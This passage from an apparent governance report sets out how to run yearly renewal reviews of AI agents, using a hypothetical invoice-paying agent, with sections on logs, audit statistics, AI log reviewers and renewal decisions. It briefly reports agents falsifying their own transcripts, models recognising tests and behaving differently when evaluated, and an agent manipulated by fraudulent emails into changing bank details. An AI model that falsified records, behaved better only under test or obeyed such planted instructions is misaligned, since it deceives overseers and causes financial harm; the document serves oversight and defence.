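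The reviewer should examine cases the agent escalated and some it didn't, since Doctronic's software made mistakes in both groups. The reviewer should also find out what the agent did when nobody answered an escalation. IMDA recommends that the software deny an action by default if human supervisors can't be reached.

The review should also include a drill in which somebody stops the agent, preferably without warning, while the reviewer times each stage from the alert to the halt. Such a drill might have exposed the confusion that delayed OpenAI's staff in September. It should last long enough for people to do the agent's work by hand. IMDA warns that staff may forget how to perform critical processes after agents take them over, and a company whose staff have forgotten will hesitate to shut its agent off.

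### Changes, conditions and benefits

A system can become unsuitable without changing. IMDA gives the example of Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company whose agent answers security questionnaires. During development, the agent sometimes gave inaccurate answers because it relied on expired documents. The developers added information about versions and expiry dates so that the agent would use only current documents. The invoice agent could similarly go wrong after tax rules change or criminals invent a new type of invoice fraud. The reviewer should ask for a dated list of such changes and find out which of last year's tests they have made obsolete.

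The review should require proof that the company has met the conditions of its last renewal. If the company promised a spending cap, the reviewer should watch the cap block a test payment. A closed ticket in a project tracker doesn't prove that the cap works. Without this check, the company can make the same promise every year and never keep it.

Benefits are harder to judge, because the reviewer has to compare the system with a realistic alternative, such as staff, simpler software or an agent with less freedom. The comparison should include the cost of supervision. IMDA reports that Dayos, an automation company, saved $121,000 a year in license fees by replacing its IT ticketing system with an agent. That figure leaves out the time of the reviewer who audits the agent's work and of the engineers who must approve its proposals for about 30 percent of tickets. Tomašev and colleagues argue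 that monitoring and assurance for high-stakes work can cost so much that using a person is cheaper.

The reviewer should also note who collected each record in the file, who could have changed it and who would lose from a bad result. These details mattered for both Cruise's video and the transcripts of OpenAI's agents. IMDA wants organizations to ensure that nobody can delete records of an agent's failures. That protects what is in the log, but the owner still decides what to log.

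### Records to request

Weak answers often describe a policy when the reviewer wanted to know what happened, so the questions below are about events or things the owner can demonstrate.

| Item | Record to request | Question that exposes a weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same system | Settings from every live copy, beside the authorized settings | Who approved each difference, and when? |
| Amount of work | Counts by task, conditions and software version | Which authorized situations did the system rarely or never meet? |
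| Outcomes | Incidents, near misses, reversals and complaints | How would you learn of harm that nobody reported to you? |
| Outside the scope | Attempted, blocked and completed actions, with severity ratings | How do you know that each failed attempt really failed? |
| Human oversight | Escalations, override rates, response times and results of the last stop drill | How long did the last unannounced stop take, and who did the work afterwards? |
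| Unused permissions | Every permission, with the date of last use | What would stop working tomorrow without this one? |
| Surroundings | Dated list of changes in law, threats, data and suppliers | Which of last year's tests no longer apply? |
| Last year's conditions | Each condition, with proof of completion | Can you show it working now? |
| Benefits | Results and full costs, beside those of an alternative | If you were starting today, would you choose this system again, and on what figures? |
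| Source of evidence | Who collected each record and who could edit it | What could the owner or vendor have left out? |

### What the published guidance leaves out

Three published guides cover parts of this list. One is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary and separate from the security framework behind federal authorizations to operate (ATOs). Its Govern 1.5 provision calls for organizations to plan periodic reviews of their risk management process and its outcomes, and to decide how often to hold them.

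The playbook adds seven suggested actions, including monitoring the system's performance and preparing for incidents, but none specifies what a periodic review should examine. Neighboring provisions fill some of the gaps by recommending an inventory that shows details such as when a model was last updated, and documents that record the business case and the alternatives considered. NIST's advice on periodic review does not cover unused permissions, the speed of human approvals or the independence of the evidence. NIST is updating the framework and will then update the playbook.

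ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), an international standard better known as ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and processes an organization uses to govern its AI. The European standards body CEN adopted it unchanged in March 2026. Managers must meet periodically to ensure that the system is effective, but the organization can choose what to measure, according to *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

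The standard thus does not include a decision on any particular agent. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which proposes adding a technical assessment to the standard's audits, notes that conformity does not certify that a deployed system is safe or secure. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) likewise describes the standard as governing an organization's processes. A company could therefore hold a certificate while its invoice agent performed badly. Managers can still choose to examine the agent, since ISO/IEC's definition of performance includes the results of using AI systems.

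*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) criticizes ISO/IEC 42001 more strongly, arguing that it manages risk to the organization, while a draft European standard for the AI Act manages risk to people outside it. This overstates the difference, because ISO/IEC 42001 also includes an assessment of the effects on individuals and society. ISO/IEC 42001 does contain little about agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds only one part that bears on them specifically, which lists "degree of autonomy" as a factor to consider.

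The Art of Service's *ISO 27001:2022 9.3.2*, a page from a compliance vendor, lists topics for managers to discuss at the equivalent meetings under the related security standard, ISO 27001. They include unfinished actions from earlier reviews, changed circumstances, audit results and outside feedback. The list in ISO/IEC 42001 is probably similar, because the two standards share a structure and core text. Such a meeting would cover last year's conditions, changed surroundings and complaints, but could easily miss unused permissions.

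A company also can't assume that this meeting satisfies Govern 1.5. In its comparison with a final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, NIST matched that provision with the clauses on risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment, but not the clause on management review.

Singapore's framework comes closest to the list because it was written for agents. The government launched it in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), and IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. It covers system changes, human oversight, permissions and logs, and calls for regular audits. It also recommends limiting an agent's authorization to a set time or session. But it does not require a yearly review or a new decision on whether an agent should continue. Organizations are expected to weigh risks against benefits when they choose a use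 for an agent, but need not repeat the comparison after a year of results. The framework also gives little guidance on who should conduct the audits.

*Beyond Task Success* (2026) points out that standards such as NIST's and ISO/IEC's explain what an organization should govern, but not where the software should check an approval limit or what evidence is needed to replay a disputed action. The company has to settle both questions when it first authorizes the agent, because a yearly reviewer can't find out when the agent last used a permission if the software never recorded it. The original authorization should therefore list the records that the renewal will need.

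### Short and full reviews

Every renewal needs at least a short answer on seven of the ten items: whether the system has changed, how much it did, what harm it caused or nearly caused, whether it left its scope, which permissions it never used, whether the owner met last year's conditions, and where the evidence came from. For a low-risk system, a sentence or two on benefits and changes in its surroundings is enough, and a quick test of the off-switch can cover oversight. If the software already keeps the records, one person could finish such a review in a day.

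High-risk systems also need:

- evidence from someone who doesn't answer to the system's owner and can see the raw records
- an unannounced stop drill
- tests in which someone tries to make the agent break its limits
- deliberate errors to see whether the human approvers catch them
- a measured comparison with the alternative

Requiring all this for every system would repeat a flaw in California's police equipment law, which calls for the same report no matter how rarely officers use the equipment.

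Dayos sorted its IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether somebody could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The same criteria work for reviews. IMDA reports that the Dayos agent handles password resets without an engineer but is not allowed to make security changes. For the invoice agent, drafting a payment would get a short review and sending one would get a full review. Sorting by task works better here than sorting by product, because the same agent does both.

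There is no known published figure for how much work a full review of an AI agent takes. The nearest comparison among the six cases is the SEC's estimate that a broker spends 160 hours a year complying with the market access rule. If each of a company's 40 agents needed that much work, the reviews would take 6,400 hours a year, or more than three people working full time. Suppose only four agents needed a full review, the other 36 took eight hours each, and one 60-hour study of laws, threats and suppliers served them all. The total would then be 988 hours, less than a sixth as much. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that the total work depends mainly on how many systems need a full review.

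Companies can also build on reviews they already conduct. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how TVS SCS UK, which runs its own AI assistant, mapped the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 onto its existing systems for managing information security, quality and other areas. A company can sensibly reuse its process for collecting evidence, but reusing last year's evidence is riskier because the review is supposed to find out what has changed.

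At $100 an hour, a 160-hour review costs $16,000. That is about 13 percent of what Dayos saves in license fees, so the review would be easy to justify for an agent with similar savings, but not for one that saves only $10,000 a year. If the risks of using the second agent call for a full review, the company would do better to give the risky part of the work back to a person than to shorten the review.

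## What a year of logs can show

Most of the ten items in a yearly review depend on logs, the time-stamped records of what the agent did. A good log can show whether a particular payment was correct, but nobody has time to check every payment. In a busy year, the invoice agent might make 120,000 payments, about 10,000 a month.

### What an entry has to contain

*RecordRoute* (2026), a study of how to trace agents' failures, represents each record in a log as

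sᵢ = (cᵢ, aᵢ, xᵢ, zᵢ),

where *c* is the step, *a* is the agent that acted, *x* is the content (messages, written reasoning and tool calls) and *z* is structural information such as the type of record. An investigator uses these to work out which agent was responsible, what kind of error it made, and which step was the earliest to decide the outcome. If the invoice agent pays a fraudster at step 9 because a helper agent accepted false bank details at step 3, a log of payments alone would point to the wrong step and the wrong agent.

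A renewal needs more than this, because the reviewer also has to connect each action with a version of the system and a permission.

| Field | Example | What the reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | Entry 418,233, 3 March, 10:42:07 | Whether entries are missing or out of order |
| Actor | Helper 2, working for the invoice agent | Which agent made the mistake |
| Version | Model, prompt and tools in use | Whether the entry is evidence about the current system |
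| Permission | This year's authorization, limit $20,000 | Whether the agent had the authority at that moment |
| Input | The invoice, and the supplier's details as they stood | What the agent could have known |
| Action | The exact amount and account sent to the bank | Whether the payment matched the invoice |
| Result | The bank's reply and reference number | Whether the money moved |
| Human decision | Who approved, and after how long | Whether anyone had time to read the invoice |

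It is easy to log the input incorrectly. If the entry only links to the supplier's record, a reviewer in December will see the bank details as corrected in April rather than those the agent used in March, and will find the agent's mistake hard to explain.

### Records the agent cannot alter

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), lists integrity and authenticity among the principles in its record-keeping guide. Records should be complete, and nobody should be able to change them without authority. This restriction has to cover the agent too, because an agent with write access to its own log could hide a mistake or delete entries while clearing disk space. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had falsified some of their own transcripts.

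The usual protection is to send each entry at once to storage that the agent and its owner cannot edit, and to chain the entries together. The software computes a short fingerprint of each entry that also depends on the fingerprint before it:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁).

If somebody later changes entry 500, its fingerprint changes, and so does every fingerprint after it. An auditor who received the latest fingerprint each night can recompute the chain and see that it no longer matches the fingerprints received.

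A chain protects an entry only after the software has written it. If the agent writes "paid invoice 8841" when the payment failed, the chain will preserve the false entry. The gateway that passes requests to the bank should therefore write the entry and include the bank's reply.

Some actions never reach the log, and auditing more entries will not reveal them. To find them, the reviewer needs a count from another source. If the bank's statements list 120,035 payments and the log has 120,000, then 35 payments bypassed the log, and those deserve attention first. Reading a file or emailing a supplier doesn't show up on a bank statement, so for these actions the reviewer has to compare the log with the mail server's and the database's own records. Those records should be outside the vendor's control, unlike the Cruise recording.

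### Six months of logs for a twelve-month review

Under the EU AI Act, a yearly reviewer may have only half a year of logs. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's page *Article 12*, but this doesn't oblige anyone to keep the logs. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to keep them for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organization that uses the system.

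If a company deleted every log entry after six months, a reviewer on the last day of the term would find records of 60,000 of the invoice agent's 120,000 payments. If the review started a month late, records of only 50,000 payments from the term would be left.

Six months is the minimum. Both articles require a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and six months would be hard to justify for a system whose permission depends on a yearly review. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change the period. Banks and other financial institutions subject to internal governance rules keep these logs with the records that financial services law requires.

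Both duties cover only logs the organization controls, and neither article gives a deployer the right to a copy of the provider's logs. The version of the Act published by the Council of the European Union requires the instructions for a high-risk system to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret its logs. A deployer that wants the provider's logs should have the contract require the provider to share them.

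The Act is also vague about what logs must contain. They must help people identify risks, detect substantial modifications and monitor the system, but the Act lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces at a distance. Those fields include when each use started and ended and who verified the results.

None of these duties applies yet. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July moved them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported. The date for AI in products already covered by EU safety law is now 2 August 2028. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, keeps the six-month minimum. It also exempts most systems already in service on those dates unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though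 systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agent that only pays suppliers is probably not high-risk, so its owner would have to set the retention period even after the rules start to apply.

Keeping the full logs for fifteen months would cover the term and leave three months to finish the review. If privacy or cost rules that out, the company could pick 50 payments at random each month and keep their full entries and invoices, which gives 600 by the end of the year. This sample would be fair, but it wouldn't let staff reliably investigate a problem they discover later. If they discover a type of fraud in November, the 50 payments saved from February may not include any examples of it.

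A company can have a written retention policy without having the logs. IAPP observes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot show that these cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. The reviewer can check whether the logs exist and can be retrieved by asking for the log of one payment from eleven months ago.

### What 600 clean audits show

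Suppose auditors pick 600 of the 120,000 payments at random, compare each with its invoice, and find no serious error. If the agent makes serious errors at a rate *p*, one random payment is free of them with probability 1 − p, and a sample of *n* payments is entirely free of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditors want the highest error rate that could still plausibly have produced a clean sample. By convention, they take the rate at which a clean sample would turn up only 5 percent of the time:

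(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Under the statistical rule of three, if a random sample of n payments contains no errors, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. For 600 clean audits, that bound is 0.5 percent, which still allows about 600 bad payments across the whole year. There may have been none, but a reviewer who writes "no serious errors" in the renewal file has evidence only that there were probably fewer than 600.

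| Clean audits | Upper bound on the error rate | Bad payments this allows in the year | Work at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,600 | 17 hours |
| 600 | 0.5% | 600 | 100 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 120 | 500 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 12 | 5,000 hours |

To support a claim that fewer than 1 payment in 10,000 is seriously wrong, auditors would need to check about 30,000 payments and find no serious errors. That is a quarter of the year's payments and more than two people's full-time work. If the claim covered only payments already made, about 26,500 would be enough, because the auditors would have checked more than a fifth of them. The reviewer would need the full 30,000 to make the claim about next year, and it would hold only if invoices and fraudsters stayed much the same.

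If the audits find one serious error, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the upper bound for 600 audits is 0.8 percent, or about 950 payments.

### After a change of model

Now suppose the vendor replaced the agent's model after eight months. If the agent made payments at a steady pace, the old model made 80,000 of them, and only the other 40,000 are evidence about the model the company is about to renew. A random sample of 600 payments would include about 200 of those 40,000. If none of the 200 contained an error, the bound for the current model would be 3/200, or 1.5 percent, three times the bound for the whole year.

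The auditors can restore the 0.5 percent bound by drawing all 600 sampled payments from the last four months. Auditing more payments would tighten the bound further, but the new model's record covers only 40,000. Even if the auditors read all of them and found no errors, the rule of three would only support a bound of about 1 in 13,000 on the error rate for future payments.

Most of the older record may still apply if the vendor fixed only a minor fault, but the reviewer has to justify that conclusion. The company can also run a few thousand of the old invoices through a test copy of the new model and compare the payments it proposes with the correct ones. This tests how the model reads invoices, but not how it handles replies from suppliers.

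### Four incidents, then nine

A reviewer will also want to know whether the agent is getting worse. Suppose it made 60,000 payments in each half of the year, with 4 incidents in the first half and 9 in the second. That increase looks alarming on a chart.

If nothing had changed, each of the 13 incidents would have been equally likely to fall in either half, like 13 tosses of a coin. The probability of 9 or more in the second half is then

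(715 + 286 + 78 + 13 + 1) / 8,192 ≈ 13%,

where the numbers in brackets count the ways to get 9, 10, 11, 12 or 13 of the incidents in that half. A perfectly stable agent would produce a rise at least this large about one year in eight. The second half would have needed 12 incidents to bring the probability below 5 percent.

A rise from 4 incidents to 9 is weak evidence that the agent has deteriorated, but it is not evidence that the agent is fine. This split is about 2.6 times as likely if the incident rate doubled as it is if the rate stayed the same. With so few incidents, the reviewer will learn more from reading all 13 than from any statistical test. Six incidents that trace back to one misread tax form should be judged differently from 13 unrelated mistakes.

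The two halves of the year may also be the wrong periods to compare, since the model changed after eight months. If 8 of the 13 incidents happened in the last four months, when a stable agent would have had about 4, the probability of at least that many by chance falls to about 3.5 percent. The reviewer should choose the dividing date from the record of changes before looking at when the incidents happened, because trying every possible date is likely to turn up one that makes the agent look bad by chance.

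### Choosing which payments to read

A random sample is as likely to include a $40 payment as a $400,000 one. If 200 of the year's payments were over $100,000, a sample of 600 would contain about one of them. It makes more sense to audit all 200 and draw the other 400 audits at random from the remaining 119,800 payments.

The auditors must then keep the two results separate. Suppose they find 4 serious errors among the large payments and none among the rest. They have read every large payment, so those 4 are all they found there and are not evidence about the small ones. Pooling the results would give 4 errors in 600 and wrongly suggest about 800 bad payments in the year. For the rest, the bound is 3/400, or about 900 payments. Auditing the large payments thus loosened the bound on the small ones a little, but this is usually worthwhile because the large payments can do far more damage.

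Auditing only the payments that a monitor has flagged is more misleading. Suppose the monitor flagged 2,400 payments and auditors found 120 serious errors among them. The company could report that its monitor had caught 120 errors, but nobody would know how many it had missed. Even if the auditors also read 600 random payments from the 117,600 it did not flag and found no errors, that group could still contain about 590. The monitor may have caught every error or only about one in six. Utah could see what Doctronic's software had missed only because doctors also reviewed the refills it had not escalated.

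### Errors that auditors miss or dispute

The rule of three assumes that auditors recognize every serious error they read. If they catch only a fraction *s* of them, the bound becomes 3/(ns). For example, if auditors catch four errors in five, 600 clean audits give a bound of 0.625 percent, or 750 payments. The company can estimate *s* by slipping copies of payments with known errors into the auditors' pile. The copies should include subtle errors, since auditors easily catch obvious ones such as an extra zero.

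Two auditors may also disagree about what counts as serious. Suppose both read all 600 payments, and one calls two of them serious while the other calls those two harmless and finds no others serious. They agree on 99.7 percent of the payments but disagree on every payment that either one called serious. If the stricter auditor is right, the upper bound is about 1,250 bad payments instead of 600. The company should define "serious" before the audit begins, for example as any payment to the wrong account or more than $1,000 too high. It should also keep both verdicts in the file, because a final figure of zero would hide the disagreement.

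### AI systems as log reviewers

Few companies will pay people to read 30,000 payments, so many will want AI to do it. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested AI reviewers on a simulated help desk that issues refunds, which is similar to the invoice agent's work. A script handled 100 requests correctly. A program then created 300 faulty runs by inserting a single mistake into each, such as issuing a refund without the required eligibility check, so Mohammadi knew what was wrong with each one.

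| Reviewer | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Eight fixed rules, no AI | 67% | 0% |
| AI that saw only the request and the final reply | 61% | 33% |
| AI told to check every step | 86% | 0% |
| A smaller AI told to check every step | 99% | 100% |

The smaller model had the best catch rate because it flagged almost everything, including all the clean runs. The catch rate also overstates how well the AI that saw only the reply performed. Four of the six kinds of mistake left the reply unchanged, so it could not detect them, yet it flagged between 34 and 76 percent of them and flagged the corresponding clean runs just as often. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the flag rate on those clean runs from the flag rate on the faulty ones. By that measure, the AI that saw only the reply scored 0.16 and the one that checked every step scored 0.83, where 1 is perfect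 and 0 means flagging faulty and clean runs equally often.

Although the AI checked every step, it caught only 9 of 50 invented promises in replies to customers, and 8 of those 9 used the same sentence. It did worse on natural mistakes than on inserted ones. When a real model handled 60 requests, fixed rules and a check of the outcome identified 13 faulty runs, but the checking AI flagged only 6 of them. The 7 it passed had all stopped too early, with a reply that sounded as if the case was settled.

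The rule of three applies to AI reviewers as well. By Mohammadi's calculation, a reviewer that raises no false alarms in 100 clean runs could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6 percent. (The rule of three gives 3 percent. Mohammadi's figure is higher because it comes from a two-sided 95 percent interval, which leaves only 2.5 percent above the upper limit.) Suppose that 600 of the invoice agent's payments were bad and an AI reviewer caught 86 percent of them. It would flag 516 bad payments and miss 84. At a false-alarm rate of 3.6 percent, it would also flag about 4,300 good ones. A person would then have to sort through about 4,800 flags, of which only about one in nine would be a real error.

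These were small open models in one simulated setting, and a company today could use much stronger ones, but other studies have found related weaknesses. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) describes an agent that was asked to buy cereal and stopped after putting it in the shopping cart. The AI reviewer concluded that the agent had made the purchase. In another case, the agent's own reasoning misled the reviewer into judging a failed run successful. A reviewer of payments should therefore see the bank's reply as well as the agent's account of it.

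Finding where a run went wrong is harder than noticing that it did. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), a single AI reviewer located 31 percent of the 281 errors that people had marked in agents' logs, and 49 percent when given a description of how the agent was built. A set of specialized reviewers, each checking one thing such as the tool calls or whether the agent had followed its plan, together located 86 percent. The set of reviewers was the paper's own design, so the result needs an independent check. The errors came from TRAIL, a collection of 148 logs with 841 marked errors, according to *CatchBench* (2026). The average log therefore has almost six errors, and a reviewer that stops at the first one will miss most of them.

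Strong models often give different causes for the same failure. *ReCast* (2026) had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each pick the step that caused the failure in 1,496 failed runs. All three picked the same step in 766 runs, and two of the three did in 346. People had to settle the remaining 384, about a quarter.

Agreement between answers doesn't prove them right either, especially when they come from copies of one model. Mohammadi also took a majority vote of three answers from the same AI, which tripled the cost without a measurable gain. The vote missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and in 32 of those, none of the three answers flagged a problem.

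For the invoice agent, fixed rules should come first, since they take little compute and can compare every amount and account with the purchase order. An AI can then review what the rules cannot check, such as emails to suppliers. People still need to audit a random sample of the payments that pass both checks, because otherwise nobody can tell how much the two checks miss.

### Tests that the agent may recognize

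Logs have a clear advantage over tests because they record real work. If a reviewer asks a test copy of the agent to pay an unlisted supplier, the result shows only how it behaves in that test. Many models can tell a test from real use, so the agent may behave differently in real use.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts from tests and real sessions and asked them to tell which were tests. Each model's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best within each commercial family (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google). People may still be better at this, since *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best model in an earlier study fell short of a simple human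 baseline.

Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognize a test, not whether they act differently when they do. They cite separate evidence that awareness affects behavior. When researchers strengthened or suppressed the signals inside a model that distinguish tests from real use, its safety-related behavior changed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found such signals in all six models it examined. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) warns that models may easily recognize current tests for deception as artificial.

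A run of 600 clean tests is weaker evidence than 600 clean payments from the log, because the rule of three holds for a random sample of the agent's work, which tests are not. An agent may also act more carefully when its payments are logged, but this matters less because the company will still be logging them next year.

The company can make its tests harder to recognize by putting them in the agent's normal queue, using realistic invoices from suppliers the agent already knows, and having the gateway hold back the money. It can also compare the test results with the log. Suppose the agent asked for approval in all 200 tests involving a new bank account, but in only 940 of 1,000 real cases. If it had the same 6 percent chance of skipping approval in each test, the chance of it asking in all 200 would be less than 1 in 100,000. Either the agent recognized the tests or they were too easy,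 and in both cases the reviewer should go by the 60 real payments that nobody approved.

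## Continue, add controls, downgrade or stop

After reading the logs and test results, the reviewer must decide what the agent may do from then on. "Renewed" is too vague an answer, because a renewal can leave everything unchanged or take away most of the agent's freedom. The company should therefore define each option by what changes the day after the decision.

| Decision | What changes the next day | Example for the invoice agent |
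|---|---|---|
| Continue unchanged | Only the end date | It makes the same payments for another year |
| Continue for a longer term | The next review is further away | Drafting payments comes up for review after two years |
| Continue with an added control | A new safeguard is working | A clerk confirms every change of bank details |
| Downgrade | The agent may do less, or needs approval more often | It drafts payments and a clerk sends them |
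| Extend briefly | The agent gets a close end date, and its owner gets a list of missing evidence | The auditors have 60 days to finish |
| Suspend | The agent stops, but can restart under the same authorization when it meets stated conditions | It stops until engineers explain a duplicate payment |
| Let the permission expire | The agent stops, loses its credentials and needs a new authorization to return | Clerks take over the payments |

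An added control has to work on the first day of the new term. If the company has only promised to build it, the agent is continuing unchanged, even if the decision is recorded as "add controls". A second AI agent that approves the first one's payments would be a weak control. Gekker and colleagues warn that agents trained on similar data are likely to share blind spots, so one may miss the other's mistakes.

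A downgrade can limit what an agent does with a tool without removing the tool entirely. Tomašev and colleagues want permissions to specify the allowed operations, such as read-only access to particular rows of a database. The invoice agent could keep reading suppliers' records but lose permission to edit their bank details.

### Four questions in order

The reviewer can reach most decisions by asking four questions:

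1. Is the evidence sufficient? If not, extend briefly with less authority, or let the permission expire if nobody can get the evidence soon.
2. Was the harm, including what near misses could have caused, within the accepted limit? If so, continue, perhaps for a longer term if the work is low-risk.
3. If not, would a specific control fix the cause? If so, test the control and then continue with it.
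4. If no control would, would less autonomy or a narrower scope bring the harm within the limit? If so, downgrade. If not, stop the agent. Suspend it if someone has a credible repair and a date for it, and otherwise let the permission expire.

Reviewers consider adding a control before a downgrade because a control usually reduces the agent's usefulness less. But they can misuse that order by adding another control every year and never reaching the fourth question. If last year's control was supposed to fix this year's problem, the reviewer should go straight to a downgrade.

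The order also leaves stopping until last, which is wrong in an emergency. If the agent may be sending money to criminals, someone should suspend it first and work through the questions afterwards. Even if an agent passes all four questions, its permission should expire if it isn't worth its cost.

### Limits set before the results

The second question works only if the company wrote the limit down when it authorized the agent. Once the results are in, people who want to continue can find almost any number acceptable. Utah had this problem with Doctronic, whose agreement set no pass mark.

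Past performance by people is a sensible starting point for setting the agent's error limit. If the clerks who used to pay the invoices made serious errors in 0.5 percent of payments, the company could set the same limit for the agent. The reviewer should compare that limit with the audit's upper bound on the agent's error rate.

A limit can also trigger a response during the year. Gekker and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how to respond when an agent crosses a threshold, for example by reducing its privileges or reversing its actions. If the invoice agent's losses pass the yearly limit in June, the payment software could restrict the agent to drafting until someone reviews it.

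Fixed limits give the owner a reason to classify errors as minor, so the definition of "serious" needs to be fixed too. The limits can also be badly chosen. The reviewer should be free to be stricter than the limits, but being more lenient should require written reasons and a second signature from someone outside the owner's department.

After a year of good results, the owner may ask to give the system more autonomy. Accurate $5,000 payments are poor evidence that the system will handle $500,000 payments accurately, so a request to raise the payment limit should go through a new authorization, as Zhang and Zhang would require.

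### Missing evidence

A lack of complaints doesn't make up for an unfinished audit, because the company would hear no complaints if the agent had done well or if nobody had checked its work. Treating a lack of complaints as success would also teach owners not to check, since an audit could only hurt their case.

*'Screening audit' as a quality assurance tool*, a study of compliance in clinical research, describes follow-up audits of 12 projects that had not responded to a screening audit and 17 that the screening had marked as serious. Auditors found critical or major violations in 7 of the 12 and 11 of the 17, so the projects that had not responded had such violations about as often as those already under suspicion. The numbers are very small, though, and the follow-up did not include projects that had responded and passed, so we cannot tell how much worse than average the non-responding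 projects were.

If evidence is missing, the agent may still have performed well, and a short extension gives the owner time to find out. Texas lawmakers used one in 2007. Most Texas state agencies must close on a set date, called a sunset date, unless the Legislature continues them, usually for 12 years. That year the Legislature extended the Office of State-Federal Relations for only two years so that its evaluation could continue, according to the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Summary of Sunset Legislation 80th Legislature* (2007).

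Short extensions are easy to abuse. The US personnel office, for example, extended all its expired authorizations at once. The company should allow only one extension per term, list the evidence it expects, reduce the agent's authority during it, and let the permission end automatically if the evidence doesn't arrive.

### Three findings about the invoice agent

Suppose the first authorization set two limits for the agent's 120,000 yearly payments. A random audit must show that no more than about 0.5 percent contain a serious error, and the company's unrecoverable losses must stay below $50,000.

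Auditors have checked 100 of the planned 600 payments and found no serious errors, but the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent, so the reviewer can't yet answer the first question. The other 500 checks would take about 83 hours at ten minutes each. The reviewer extends the permission for 60 days, and a clerk approves every payment above $10,000 until the auditors finish.

All 600 audited payments are clean, but three fraudsters persuaded the agent by email to change suppliers' bank details, and the company lost $180,000. The evidence is sufficient, and the loss is over the limit. All three frauds have the same cause, which a specific control addresses. After any change of bank details, the payment software holds the money until a clerk has called the supplier on the number already on file. With 1,000 changes a year and ten minutes a call, this takes about 167 hours a year. Staff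 replay the three frauds on a test copy and the hold works each time, so the reviewer renews the authorization for a year with the new control.

**The errors have no common cause.** Auditors find serious errors in 9 of the 600 payments, or 1.5 percent, which suggests about 1,800 over the year. The agent misread credit notes, paid some invoices twice and confused currencies, so no single control would fix the problem, but reducing the agent's autonomy might. If the agent drafts each payment and a clerk spends half a minute checking it, the checks take 1,000 hours a year, about half of one person's job. To bring the error rate down to 0.5 percent, the clerk has to catch two errors in three. The reviewer tests this by planting known errors among the drafts. If the clerk catches enough of them, the reviewer downgrades the agent to drafting; otherwise, the permission expires.

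The unfinished audit leads to the mildest-looking record, with no errors and no losses, yet the reviewer can't give that agent a full year.

### Who decides

The person who decides shouldn't depend on the agent or answer to its owner. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Guide to the Texas Sunset Process* (2006) shows how to divide the work. The agency under review writes a self-evaluation, then the commission's staff evaluate the agency and publish a report. The commission hears from the agency and the public before making recommendations, and the Legislature makes the final decision.

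For the invoice agent, the head of accounts payable could write the self-evaluation, an internal auditor could check it, and an executive whose budget doesn't benefit from the agent could decide. A small company may have no such executive. Two department heads could then judge each other's agents, though each would have a reason to be lenient.

The decision needs written reasons, partly because next year's reviewer may be someone else. Ethics boards, the committees that approve research on people, already have this problem. *Managing What You Can't Measure* notes that the members who review a continuing study may not be those who first approved it. US rules require the minutes to explain only disputed decisions, and the minutes often contain little more than the legal minimum. A board can therefore renew a study without knowing what worried the earlier members.

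The record for an AI agent should give the answer to each of the four questions, with the evidence for each answer. It should also state the best argument against the decision and what finding would have changed it. The record needn't be longer than a page.

Owners should be able to appeal to someone who had no part in the decision. Any restriction should stay in force during the appeal, as it does for California's driverless cars. Suppliers, clerks and others who deal with the agent should also be able to challenge a renewal. If only owners can appeal, reviewers will face challenges only when they refuse, which makes approval the easier choice.

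### A fallback that works

A reviewer can't realistically refuse renewal if the company has no other way to pay its suppliers. The agent makes about 480 payments each working day. At five minutes each, doing this by hand would take 40 hours a day, or five full-time clerks. If the company has kept only two clerks, they can make about 190.

The company should work out in advance what those two clerks would do. They might pay small suppliers and urgent bills first, while older software with fixed rules handles regular payments such as rent. The yearly stop drill should test this plan, because the clerks may no longer have bank access or know which supplier needs which form.

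Texas makes it practical to refuse renewal by giving an abolished agency a year to wind down. The state can also abolish an agency but keep its work going. According to the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*, the Legislature let the Texas Lottery Commission expire in 2025 and moved the lottery and charitable bingo to another state department. A company could similarly give itself three months to hire clerks or change vendors while the agent only drafts payments. If even drafting payments is too dangerous, the company needs the emergency arrangement from the first day.

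### Why reviewers usually say yes

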